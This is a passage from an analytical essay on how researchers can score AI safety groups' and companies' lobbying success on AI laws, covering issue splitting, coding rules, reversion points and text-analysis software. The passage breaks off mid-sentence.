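In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and both conservative and liberal think tanks among the opponents. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. President Trump signed the bill without it three days later, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

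Any safety group that works through state legislatures had good reason to want the moratorium gone. It got what it wanted, but the final statute contains no moratorium clause for a researcher to score. Put the issue on a scale where 0 leaves states free to regulate AI and 100 bars them for ten years. The group's position, the reversion point and the outcome are all 0. Its distance score is therefore perfect, but its gain is zero:

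gain from the status quo = |0 − 0| − |0 − 0| = 0

gain from the bill = |0 − 100| − |0 − 0| = 100

A company that wanted the full ten years also gains 0 measured from the status quo, but it loses 100 measured from the bill. Measuring from the status quo therefore gives the winner and the loser of this dispute the same score. In the INTEREURO study this problem mostly affected business, but here it affects the safety groups.

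Defensive wins should count somewhere, but the researcher needs to limit which ones. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a CCIA analysis reported by Broadband Breakfast. An organisation that opposed all of them could claim about a thousand victories, most of them over bills that might have died without its help. Animal Ask raises a similar doubt about studies in which lobbying for the status quo appears very effective. If the status quo was likely to survive anyway, the lobbying may have made no difference. The case for counting the moratorium's defeat is stronger than most, because the moratorium was part of a major bill that became law within days of the vote.

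The vote did not settle the dispute over *pre-emption*, the overriding of state law by federal law. Alvarez's *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025) reports that by 17 November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering another attempt through the annual defence bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes three later federal actions, none of them a statute. An executive order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation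 would override some state AI laws where the two conflict.

The FRONTIER Act would be one if Congress passed it. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. Broadband Breakfast noted that she had not released the full revised text as of 29 November.

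Pressure for pre-emption may also have led a state to change its law without any federal statute. Colorado faced suits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 AI Act. The governor signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements. The timing alone does not prove that the suits caused the change.

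This history makes the scoring date important. Opponents of pre-emption had won on 4 July 2025 and had still prevented a federal statute at the end of November 2026, but a new Congress could reverse that result in 2027. If it passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, safety groups might lose some of what they had gained from SB 53 or the RAISE Act, even if neither law's text changed. Repeated attempts to pass the same proposal should count as one issue, because defeating it in a budget bill and then in a defence bill preserves the same status quo.

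### One dispute or five

Researchers have to split laws to some extent. As Dür points out, a group may win the one part of a law it cares about and lose the rest, and a single score for the whole law would hide this. But the more finely researchers split a law, the harder it is to find out what each actor wanted.

The number of issues varied widely even within Schneider and Baltz's study. For the proposal on scrapping old vehicles, experts named five disputed points in the United Kingdom, two in Germany, and one each in Finland and the Netherlands. Some of this variation must be real, because each country held its own negotiations. Some may also arise because experts divided the issues differently, and the published counts don't show how much each factor contributed.

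Splitting issues finely becomes misleading when it counts an easy win several times. Suppose a safety group demands published safety plans and annual audits, and gets only the plans. It scores 50 per cent. If the researcher divides the plans into risk thresholds, cybersecurity, incident response and decisions about internal use, all of which the FRONTIER Act would require a plan to cover, the group attains four of five demands, or 80 per cent, although neither the law nor the group's wishes have changed. An opponent could instead keep the plans as one demand and divide the audits into who pays, who chooses the auditor, how often audits take place and who reads the results, which would lower the score to 20 per cent.

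Schneider and Baltz found similar results when they analyzed whole proposals instead of separate issues. But their results average over many groups and proposals, so the choice of unit may still affect one safety group's score on one law.

### Should important issues count for more?

A simple count of successes can understate how much a group got of what mattered to it. Dür imagines a group that succeeds on 20 per cent of the issues and fails on the other 80 per cent, which a simple count would suggest is a sign of little influence. Dür thinks the group should count as quite influential if the successes were on issues highly salient to it, perhaps because it spent its resources on them, and it hardly cared about the rest.

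To put numbers on this, let the group divide 100 points among ten issues according to their importance:

weighted score = points on the issues it won ÷ points on all issues

A group that wins two of ten equally weighted issues scores 20 per cent. If those two issues carry 40 points each and the other eight carry 2.5 each, its score rises to 80 per cent.

Weights can also lower a score. Suppose the group with eight demands gives 20 points in total to the three it attained, 20 to audits, and 60 to the four that never reached a bill. Its score falls from 38 to 20 per cent on the full list, and from 75 to 50 per cent on the bill. An AI safety group could well be in this position, since the measures that would restrict development most are among the hardest to pass.

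The case for weighting is that leaving issues unweighted is also a judgement about importance. It means counting a 15-day reporting deadline the same as a licensing system, which no safety group would do. The main argument against weighting is that salience is hard to measure. Dür calls it evidently very important but very difficult to establish over many cases. Before the vote, a group may exaggerate the importance of a demand it plans to trade away, and afterwards it may say it cared most about whatever it won.

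Schneider and Baltz collected expert estimates of salience, meaning how much a whole proposal mattered to a group, on a scale from 0 to 100. General producer groups averaged 75 and general consumer groups 61, but this difference did not appear to explain why consumers did worse. Salience had no detectable direct effect on how much a group gained or lost (a coefficient of −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04), and including it did not change the comparison between types of group. Because the estimates covered whole proposals, they don't show whether weighting the issues within one law would change a group's score.

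For AI laws, equal weights are the better default because anyone can check them. A weighted score is also worth reporting if a group stated its priorities before the vote, for instance by saying it would oppose the bill without a particular provision.

### A rule to fix before scoring

Many of these choices are defensible in either direction, so a researcher who makes them after reading the law can steer the result, even unintentionally. The following rule settles them beforehand:

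1. Choose a closing date for evidence of what the actors wanted, such as the day before the legislature's final vote. Choose a separate date for the state of the law, and ignore later amendments or pre-emption.
2. Collect demands from safety groups, companies and trade bodies alike. Use their submissions, letters and testimony on the bill, plus general policy platforms from the three years before it. The platforms bring back demands such as licensing, and they are especially useful for groups that sponsored the bill.
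3. Include an issue if at least two actors took different public positions on it, whether or not it reached a bill. Leave out provisions that nobody contested.
4. Split an issue only if some actor wanted one part without the other. The legislature's decision to keep one part and drop another is not a reason to split, because the outcome would then be shaping the list.
5. Include a defensive issue only if the unwanted text had passed a committee or a chamber, or was part of a bill awaiting a final vote. Count repeated attempts once, and report defensive issues separately from new duties.
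6. Record how far each issue got. Report one score for the full list and another for the issues that reached a bill, with the number of issues behind each.
7. Give every issue equal weight in the main score. Take any salience weights from documents that predate the closing date.

Two people should apply the rule independently. Before anyone compares the demands with the law, they should publish the list they agreed on and the issues they disagreed about.

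## Placing groups and laws on a scale

After settling the list of issues, researchers have to express each position as a number. In the INTEREURO study, Commission officials did this from memory. For the AI laws, working from documents is more practical because safety groups, companies and trade bodies have published letters, position papers and testimony. People called coders read these texts and assign the numbers.

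### A written rule for each value

Take the issue of what a law demands from the developers of the most capable AI models. An invented coding rule could look like this:

| Value | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific to these models |
| 25 | The developer publishes a safety plan |
| 50 | The developer also assesses severe risks, reduces them and answers to a regulator |
| 75 | An outside assessor also has to approve the model before release |
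| 100 | Developers stop training the largest models |

Each value on the scale stands for something a lawyer could look for in a text. Without this rule, one coder might score "strong independent oversight" at 70 and another at 95, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

The coders should place the law before they read what anyone asked for. They read the binding articles of the final version and give it the highest value whose conditions it fully meets. If a law requires developers to hire an outside assessor but lets them release the model whatever the assessor finds, it scores 50, because nobody has to approve the release. The coders can then place the reversion point using the statutes in force on the day of the vote.

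The coders then assign each group a value on each issue, based on what the group wants the law to require, regardless of how alarmed or relaxed it sounds. For each value, they copy out the supporting sentence with its date and addressee so that others can check it. If a group names a preferred option and a fallback, they code the preferred option as its position and note the fallback separately. If the group doesn't mention the issue, they leave the cell empty.

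The date of the document matters because groups adjust their requests as a bill develops. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* measures groups' positions around when the Commission begins to consult stakeholders, before it makes a formal proposal. This captures what groups wanted before they saw what could pass. But for the AI Act, that date would be early 2020, long before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. A workable compromise is to use the first document in which a group tells the legislature its position on the issue, and to code later documents separately.

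### Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders should do all of this independently, with a third person to settle disagreements. Before the third person steps in, the researchers calculate how well the two agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that the INTEREURO team used, is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

On a numerical scale, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between the two coders' values for the same group. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference across all pairs of values, regardless of coder or group.

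Suppose one coder places five organisations at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the other places them at 0, 50, 50, 75 and 100. They differ once, by 25 points. Observed disagreement is 625 ÷ 5 = 125, expected disagreement is 2,625, and alpha is 0.95. Suppose instead that all five are safety groups, and one coder places them at 75, 75, 100, 100 and 100, while the other places them at 100, 75, 100, 100 and 100. The coders again differ once, by 25 points, so observed disagreement is still 125. But expected disagreement is only about 292, because all the values are 75 or 100, and alpha drops to 0.57.

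A study that codes only safety groups may therefore look unreliable even when its coders rarely disagree. The low alpha is still a fair warning, because these coders cannot tell one safety group from another, even though they can tell a safety group from a company. The INTEREURO team's alpha of 0.87 came from an easier task, with groups spread along the line and only three categories to choose from. According to *Measuring lobbying success spatially*, one of the team's two coders was a co-author and the other was a departmental colleague of another co-author. Many researchers have sympathies about AI laws, so at least one coder should come from outside the project.

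### What a group asks for and what it wants

Even perfect agreement between coders establishes only what a group asked for in a document. A group may ask for more than it expects to get, as the parents did in their speed-limit leaflet. It may also ask for less than it wants, because legislators ignore requests that have no chance of passing.

The Future of Life Institute made different requests within four months. Its open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a six-month pause. In July, Brakel and Uuk (2023), writing for the institute in *FLI Position Paper*, did not ask for a pause but asked the EU's legislators to amend the AI Act, including by requiring outside assessment of general-purpose systems before deployment.

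On the invented line above, the letter belongs at 100 and the July paper at 75. Suppose, for illustration, that coders put the final Act at 50 and the reversion point at 0:

| Document coded | Position | Distance | Gain | Ratio score | Pair points against a company at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July paper | 75 | 25 | 50 | 1.20 | ½ |
| March letter | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0 |

Coding the institute's position from the letter instead of the July paper doubles its distance from the law and turns a tie with the company into a defeat. The gain stays at 50 because both positions lie beyond the outcome. If the coders treat a pause as a separate issue, however, the letter adds a demand with a gain of zero, which cuts the institute's mean gain over the two issues to 25. The July paper takes no position on a pause, so the gain coded from it stays at 50.

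The July paper looks like the document further from the institute's ideal point, because its requests seem adjusted to what the co-legislators might accept. It says the institute's position was reached "taking into account the positions of the co-legislators", and it calls for "tweaks". Brakel and Uuk combined the Council's and the Parliament's texts to write their preferred definition of general-purpose AI, and they offered substitute wording in case the Parliament's separate category of "foundation models" survived.

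The letter may exaggerate what the Future of Life Institute wanted. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) similarly presented the proposed pause as a way to channel political will towards longer-term rules. On that reading, the demand had largely served its purpose once people were arguing about it. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting a global conversation about AI risk.

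But a group can want something it does not expect to get. In the same interview, Tegmark argued for safety standards, modelled on drug approval, that would themselves halt some of the riskiest work. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. This suggests an ideal point nearer to 100 than to 75, although a statement from 2025 is only indirect evidence of what the institute wanted in 2023.

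A coder could also score the Future of Life Institute using other documents. The institute published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* in August 2021, and a joint letter with Encode Justice on AI licensing in American policy in October 2023. A coder who wanted a flattering or unflattering score could probably find a document to support it.

Asking for less than it wants can also lower a group's gain score. Suppose a group's ideal point is 100, but it asks for only 25 because it thinks nothing more can pass, and the law lands at 50. Based on the request, its gain is 25 − 25 = 0, even though the law went further than the group asked. Based on its ideal point, the gain is 100 − 50 = 50.

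No coding rule can recover an ideal point that a group has kept private. Researchers can calculate the main score from the document addressed to the legislature, calculate another from the group's most ambitious statement in the same period, and publish both. They should label the main score "attainment of stated positions". In explaining the INTEREURO interviews, *Measuring lobbying success spatially* likewise says that experts can estimate an actor's "revealed position".

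### How an extreme group stretches the line

In the INTEREURO interviews, the positions of the two groups furthest apart set the ends of each scale, so the units depended on who had lobbied. This can badly distort the scores in AI policy, where some groups want a ban and others want a reporting form.

Suppose a bill's sponsor wants a strict audit law, which the coders place at 100. The reversion point is 0 and the legislature passes a law at 40. The sponsor's gain is

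|100 − 0| − |100 − 40| = 100 − 60 = 40

Then another group joins the debate and demands a complete ban on advanced AI. The ban becomes the new 100, and the coders decide that the strict audit law belongs at 50 on the redrawn line. The law the legislature passed moves from 40 to 20, and the sponsor's gain becomes

|50 − 0| − |50 − 20| = 50 − 30 = 20

The sponsor's position and the law are unchanged, but the sponsor's gain halves. Its distance score also halves, from 60 to 30, which makes the sponsor look more successful. The ratio score rises slightly, from 0.88 to 0.92. For a company that wanted no law, the loss falls from 40 to 20.

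Within a single issue, redrawing the scale shrinks all the gains by the same proportion, so their order does not change. This becomes a problem when researchers average over issues. If the sponsor gained 40 on each of two issues and the group that wants a ban joins only one of them, the sponsor's mean gain falls from 40 to 30, because the issue with the most radical participant counts for less. The cruder count of wins and losses changes too, since a gain of 8 becomes a gain of 4, which counts as a draw.

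A missing extreme group causes the opposite problem. In the dispute over tyre noise, Dür and colleagues found motoring associations in the middle of the scale, and the final law fell between them and the environmental groups. If the environmental groups had not taken part, the motoring associations might have defined the top of the scale, and the law would have scored above 100. The researchers did allow the EU institutions and governments to take positions outside the range, and then rescaled the issue to fit. A government with an extreme position could therefore push all the interest groups' scores closer together.

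The best remedy is to fix the anchors by legal content before reading anyone's position, as in the table of values above. An organisation that demands something stronger than the top value scores 100, with a note. The scale then stays the same whichever groups are studied, and researchers can use it for the EU, California and New York alike. However, a group that wants a six-month pause and one that wants a permanent ban both score 100. If that difference matters to the study, a ban should be a separate issue.

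With fixed anchors, the researcher must also judge how far apart the values should be. The law does not establish that the step from a safety plan to a risk assessment is as large as the step from outside approval to a halt in training. Suppose the five values were 0, 10, 30, 60 and 100 instead of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The final Act in the earlier illustration would move from 50 to 30, and the gain based on the July paper would fall from 50 to 30. A company that wanted only safety plans would go from a gain of zero to a loss of 10. Researchers should try at least two spacings and report which findings hold under all of them.

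Another check is to divide the gain by the distance at which the actor started:

share of the gap closed = gain ÷ |x − RP|

The sponsor closed 40 ÷ 100 = 40 per cent of the gap on the original line and 20 ÷ 50 = 40 per cent on the redrawn one, so stretching the line doesn't change the result. But the formula gives extreme scores to actors near the reversion point. If a company stands at 5 and the law is at 40, the law is 30 points further from the company's position than the reversion point was. The company's original gap was only 5 points, so it scores minus 600 per cent. A company exactly at the reversion point can't be scored, because the formula would divide by zero. This check therefore suits safety groups that wanted a large change, but is no use for comparing them with companies that wanted none.

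### When one line is not enough

So far each issue has had its own line. Putting every group on one general line from permissive to strict, and scoring the whole law on it, would save a lot of work. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) made the closest published attempt to measure AI positions this way in *AI regulation in the European Union*. They studied the same 2020 consultation that supplied Lake's position papers. They assumed that the main conflict was between innovation and protection, and expected business to lean further towards innovation than other organisations.

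The consultation drew 1,216 responses. Tallberg and colleagues removed anonymous responses and those from private citizens or from outside the EU, which left 505. About 40 per cent came from companies and business associations. The researchers gave each respondent two scores by averaging its answers to two sets of six questions in the Commission's questionnaire, on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). One set covered worries, such as whether AI might endanger safety, breach fundamental rights or discriminate. The other covered the importance of mandatory requirements on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight.

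| Type of respondent | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

In estimates from statistical models, business was less worried than other groups and less keen on strict rules, as the researchers had predicted, though it still rated mandatory requirements as important. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Estimated business support for requirements fell from about 4.4 where the sector was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest. Technology companies and their associations seemed less worried than other businesses, but the evidence for this was weak, and their support for requirements was statistically indistinguishable from that of other businesses.

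The design has advantages for a study of attitudes because everyone answered the same questions and no coder had to interpret a vague paragraph. Tallberg and colleagues also analyzed each question separately and got very similar results, so the findings do not depend on any single question in the average.

The line is much less useful for scoring AI safety groups. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, support for requirements averages about 80 for business and 93 for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). That leaves only seven points for groups more demanding than the average NGO. A consumer group that wants good record-keeping and a safety group that wants the state to license training runs could both answer 5 to every question. The questions also measure how important respondents think rules are, rather than how strict they want them to be. A company may think rules on human oversight are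 very important because it wants them to be clear and light.

The questionnaire hardly covered catastrophic risk. A respondent could express worry about loss of control over AI under "safety", but the same answer could reflect worry about faulty industrial robots. None of the requirements in the questionnaire concerned a pause, a licence or a computing-power threshold. That was reasonable in 2020, when the Commission was consulting on AI in general, but the scale therefore omits safety groups' most distinctive demands.

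The line also combines how strict a law should be with which systems it should cover. In its FAQs, the Future of Life Institute emphasised that the proposed pause concerned a very small number of developers and was not a ban on AI research in general. That position is close to maximum strictness for a few models but leaves most others free. A digital-rights group might instead want tough rules for police and hiring systems and care little about the size of the model behind them. Both groups could be placed at 90 on a line for protection. A law that bound only the largest models would give the safety group much more of what it wanted, but the two groups' scores would be identical.

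In practice the two agendas overlap. Brakel and Uuk discussed discrimination and elections as well as biological weapons. They also disputed that safety and growth conflict. Their example was commercial aviation, a heavily regulated industry where the risk of death fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5 per cent a year. Tallberg and colleagues concede that the relationship may be more complicated than a trade-off, and base their argument on the fact that those involved perceive a tension. But at least one prominent safety group did not describe its position in terms of that tension.

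Using a separate line for each issue avoids most of these problems. Before accepting a line, the coders can check whether each actor would like options less the further they are from its favourite. A company might accept confidential government tests, which are strict, but object strongly to publishing its safety plans, which seems a milder duty. A safety group might want a halt in training but still prefer no law to a weak one that reassures the public. Neither actor's preferences fit the invented line from 0 to 100, so a gain score would misstate how either fared. The company's position would need separate lines for secrecy and strictness. The safety group's preference has two peaks, so its score should carry a warning.

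### When the reversion point is uncertain

The reversion point is hard to place for the state laws because a federal law might replace them. If California had not acted, there could have been no rules or, later, a national rule.

Return to the invented law on incident reporting, where the safety group stood at 80, the company at 30, the law at 60 and the reversion point at 0. The group gained 60 and the company gained nothing. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that Congress will pass a federal duty at 40. The effect depends on what the federal law does to stronger state laws:

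- If the federal law is only a minimum, the state law survives at 60. Without the state law, policy would have been at 40, so the group gains 20 and the company loses 20. Over both possibilities, the group's average gain is ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 20 = 50, and the company's is −5.
- If the federal law overrides the state law, policy ends up at 40 whether the state acted or not, and both actors' gains are zero in that case. The average is ¾ × 60 = 45 for the group and 0 for the company.

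Analysts should calculate the gain from each possible reversion point and then average the gains. Averaging the reversion points first, which gives 10 for a federal minimum, produces the right result for the safety group but doubles the company's loss to 10, because the company's position lies between the two possible reversion points.

The larger difficulty is that coders have no good source for the probability itself. It may even depend on the state law, since Congress has less reason to override state AI rules if no state has any. The INTEREURO researchers were cautious with gaps of this kind. Dür and colleagues had no reversion point for 11 of the 112 issues and left those issues out of the main scores. Eight outcomes were also missing. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* fills in three with the reversion point, because officials had confirmed that the proposals would be withdrawn,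 and leaves the other five blank even though failure seemed likely.

For state AI laws, it makes more sense to use the law in force on the day of the state's final vote as the main reversion point than to leave every affected issue blank, which would remove nearly all of them. Anyone can look up the law in force on that day. The study should also publish results using a federal minimum and a federal override as reversion points. If a group's gain is positive under one reversion point and negative under another, the study should report the sign as unknown.

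## Coding positions by software and language models

Two coders can read every letter about one state bill, but the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI drew 440 position papers, so researchers have turned to software. Depending on the program, the software turns each document's text into a position on a scale, a profile of topics, or a code with a written reason.

### How Wordfish places a text

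Wordfish, a program that Slapin and Proksch published in 2008, estimates positions from how often each text uses each word. If some groups keep writing "burden" and others keep writing "mandatory", the counts alone may be enough to line the groups up. Nobody tells the program which words matter. Its model is

count of word j in text i ~ Poisson(λᵢⱼ)

λᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼ × ωᵢ)

The Poisson distribution describes how often something occurs when it has a known average rate. Here λ is that average, the number of times the model expects the word in the text. It depends on four quantities:

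- α allows for the length of the text
- ψ allows for how common the word is in general
- β is how strongly the word separates one end of the line from the other
- ω is the author's position, which is what the researcher wants to know

In an invented example, two papers of equal length have an α of 0 and positions of −1 and +1. If "burden" has a ψ of 1 and a β of −1, its expected count is exp(1 + 1) = 7.4 in the first paper and exp(1 − 1) = 1 in the second. A word such as "the" has a β near 0, so its expected count is about the same in both papers and it provides almost no information about their positions. In practice, the program starts with only the word counts and adjusts all four quantities until the expected counts fit the real ones as closely as possible.

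The formula gives the same answer if every β and every ω changes sign, so the program's output doesn't show which end of the line is strict and which is permissive. The researcher has to determine that by reading the texts. The program also sets the average position to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 on every issue, so a distance of 1 on audits can't be compared with a distance of 1 on fines, and averaging raw gain scores over several issues is not meaningful.

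### Klüver's comparison of consultation papers with EU proposals

In *Measuring Interest Group Influence Using Quantitative Text Analysis*, Klüver (2009) proposed comparing groups' positions with the final policy in this way. A conference draft, *Interest group influence on EU policy-making* (Klüver, 2009), sets out the procedure and gives preliminary results for 15 Commission proposals.

For each proposal, she used the groups' submissions to an online consultation, the Commission's consultation paper, and the preamble of the proposal that followed. She counted a group as successful if the Commission moved towards it between the consultation paper and the preamble. To get round the problem of distances, she also tried two other measures, which were whether the gap between the group and the Commission had shrunk, and by what proportion. The three measures correlated at 0.82 or more.

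Before the analysis, Klüver removed contact details and any Commission questions that groups had copied into their answers, because the copied questions would have made a group look closer to the Commission than it was. She also left out submissions that were not in English or had fewer than 100 words. Software then deleted common words, reduced the rest to their stems, and dropped every stem that appeared in 15 per cent of the texts or fewer. That last step could remove much of what sets AI safety groups' papers apart. If only 10 papers out of 100 mention superintelligence, for example, the software drops the word.

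Of the groups defending a cause, 50.0 per cent succeeded, compared with 52.4 per cent of those representing a section of society, such as an industry, but the difference was not statistically significant. These figures concern the Commission's proposals, before the Parliament and the Council amended them. They are also based on preambles, which explain a law's purposes, rather than on the articles that contain its duties.

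As validation, Klüver cites her own earlier test, in which Wordfish's estimates correlated highly with hand-coded positions and with estimates from Wordscores, a program that needs reference texts with known positions.

### Shared vocabulary is not agreement

Bunea and Ibenskas (2015) got a less encouraging result in *Quantitative text analysis and the study of EU lobbying and interest groups*. They compared software estimates with careful human coding of the same documents, from a consultation on carbon dioxide emissions from cars. The two matched only to a limited degree, and the choice between them changed the findings about which groups had succeeded. They also found that EU position papers fit the method's assumptions badly. According to Egerod (2016), in *Poisson Scaling of Interest Group Positions from Text in EU Consultations*, the method assumes, among other things, that similar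 kinds of authors wrote the texts for the same purpose and in the same terminology.

Two groups can use almost the same words to ask for opposite things, which makes their positions hard to score by counting words. "We support mandatory audits" and "We oppose mandatory audits" differ by one word in four. In party manifestos, for which Slapin and Proksch designed the program, word choice often reveals the author's side, but in a technical consultation everyone has to use the Commission's terms. According to ECPR's *Innovative Computational Methods for Interest Group Research* (2025), a conference panel outline, word counts work poorly on such documents because phrasing carries much of the meaning, and scholars of interest groups have often gone back to manual coding.

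Klüver (2015) replied to each objection and concluded that none of them prevents researchers from using the method successfully. Egerod tested when that conclusion holds. He hand-coded 151 documents from three consultations on financial regulation, which he chose because they were technical and drew many kinds of organisation. He then ran Wordfish repeatedly, removing a few documents each time, and checked how closely its ranking matched his own. The match was good when the texts were numerous, long enough and similar in kind.

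Disputes over AI bills may meet none of those conditions. A safety group's two-page letter, a company's legal analysis and a professor's testimony are very different kinds of text, and there may be only a few dozen texts in total. Egerod's own benchmark was also coarse, because he combined the five to nine separate issues he identified in each consultation into one scale from less regulation to more. So even where Wordfish agreed with him, it measured only a general attitude to regulation, which is not enough to score positions on audits and incident reports separately.

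Egerod's simulations show that when a study measures success with error and then estimates its causes with a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, the estimated effects shrink towards zero. Klüver could therefore have found no difference between cause groups and sectional groups even if there was one.

A test on party manifestos supports the same conclusion. EUROPP (2017), a politics blog at the London School of Economics, compared ways of placing parties on immigration. Expert judgements and two kinds of manual coding broadly agreed, while Wordfish, Wordscores and a keyword dictionary gave poor or inconsistent results. In some countries and elections the automated estimates came close to the expert and manual ones, but with unexpected outliers. One outlier has little effect on an average over hundreds of groups, but it could be the safety group whose score readers want to know.

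Loehr, whose thesis applied software to the AI Act consultation, presents algorithms as a way to avoid bias. They remove the bias of an official who misremembers a negotiation, but the researcher still decides which words to delete and what the line means.

### Lake's comparison of consultation papers with the final AI Act

Lake counted themes rather than placing positions on a single line. He considered using language models, but they needed more computing power than he had and he found them too opaque, so he wrote fixed rules that anyone could inspect.

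His program split each of the 326 papers into sentences and searched them for trigger words. It put sentences containing "certification" under standards, for example, and those containing "impact assessment" under risk assessment. Each rule had a weight from 1 to 4, with higher weights for explicit demands than for descriptions. If a sentence matched several rules, the program kept the one with the highest weight, and it ignored sentences that matched none. It then added up the weights by theme and adjusted for length to produce a profile of what each paper emphasised.

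Lake then used a standard clustering method to group papers with similar profiles. He tested between three and ten clusters and settled on six, which he named technical governance, rights, innovation and competitiveness, general or mixed governance, industry, and medical and sectoral safety. He describes the choice as a compromise. Five clusters gave nearly the same result, and the boundaries are not sharp. Companies and business associations supplied about 70 per cent of the papers in the industry cluster, while the largest cluster, technical governance, included papers from every type of organisation.

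He ran the same rules over the Commission's 2020 White Paper and the final Act, and compared profiles by *cosine similarity*. This treats each profile as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two profiles theme by theme and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their size. Because the profiles contain no negative numbers, the result ranges from 0 for no shared themes to 1 for identical proportions. If a paper devotes 80 per cent of its emphasis to oversight and 20 per cent to innovation, and a law devotes 70 and 30 per cent, their similarity is 0.99. The similarity would be the same if the paper devoted that 80 per cent to arguing against oversight.

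On this measure, the technical governance cluster lost the least similarity between the White Paper and the Act, closely followed by the mixed cluster, and the innovation and industry clusters lost the most. (The caption to Lake's chart says that negative changes mean more alignment with the Act. By his own definition, similarity to the Act minus similarity to the White Paper, they mean less, which is also what his text says, so the caption is probably a slip.)

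Lake attributes the pattern to legal form, but it may instead come from his trigger words. The words "regulation" and "regulatory" put a sentence under the theme of governance and regulation, which grew by far the most between the two texts. The AI Act is legally a regulation, and its articles constantly refer to "this Regulation". Unless the full coding rules excluded that phrase, the Act would score high on this theme whatever it required, and papers that often used the word would appear to match it. Recounting without the phrase would show how much of the result depends on it.

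Other triggers caused smaller errors. The rules put one of the coded sentences that Lake prints as examples under market competitiveness because it names the Catalan Competition Authority. They put another, in which the biometrics company IDEMIA says that citizens should learn about the benefits of facial recognition, under biometrics and surveillance. That theme gained emphasis in the Act partly because the Act restricts such systems, so IDEMIA's praise would have made its paper look closer to a law that limits its product.

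It is also unclear how much of the text the rules coded. Lake writes that they coded about 9 per cent of sentences on average, but his appendix gives a median of 51 per cent of sentences left uncoded per paper, which would mean the rules coded nearly half. He checked random samples of coded sentences by hand but reports no accuracy figure.

The most awkward finding for AI safety groups is that the theme of risk and safety lost emphasis between the White Paper and the Act, although the Act sorts AI systems by risk. Lake attributes this to particular procedures replacing general talk of risk. A safety group whose paper was full of warnings would then appear to have moved away from the law even if the law turned each warning into a duty. Because the thesis measures emphasis and not direction, its clusters cannot be used as preference attainment scores.

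### Comparing meanings

Newer software can detect that "outside assessor" and "independent auditor" mean much the same thing. An *embedding* model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and passages with related meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how alike two lists are. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* uses this technique and also tests the kind of language model behind chatbots.

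Its creators interviewed 24 experts, then wrote 31 descriptions of things a policy might contain, such as third-party audits or whistleblower protection. They cut 91 policy documents into 1,854 overlapping passages of 200 words and compared every passage with every description. A document's score for each description is the score of its best-matching passage. A short clause therefore still counts in a long law, but one passage can set the score for the whole law.

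The scores show whether a topic is present, but the instrument's creators say it does not distinguish a provision that promotes something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption. A clause that excuses small developers from audits could therefore score high on audits.

The instrument also did not clearly separate safety from related topics. The 20 documents that the researchers themselves had filed under safety and security averaged 53.3 on that heading and 54.7 on national security. Cybersecurity appears under both headings, which explains much of the overlap. Still, a study that relied on these scores could easily credit a safety group with a provision aimed at foreign hackers.

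The researchers gave six commercial language models the same descriptions and prompt and asked for scores from 0 to 100 with reasons. The models usually identified the same main subject for a document, but their scores differed. On the AI provisions of a US defence bill, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave national security 71.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave it 38.75, while the embedding method gave it 60.2. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Gemini and xAI's Grok 4.1 gave antitrust 100 and industrial policy almost nothing, while the embedding method gave antitrust 50 and industrial policy 39.

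These gaps show how far the language models differed from the researchers' own embedding scores. They are not error rates, because without a comparison to human coders there is no way to tell which score was right. The researchers also used a prompt that an ordinary analyst might write, without tuning it for each model, and newer models may do better. The test does show that a study's scores can depend heavily on which model the researcher uses. However, the researchers asked the models about topics, while preference attainment requires judging whether a clause gives a group what it asked for.

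### One demand and one clause

An invented pair shows how each kind of software could get that question wrong. A safety group asks for this:

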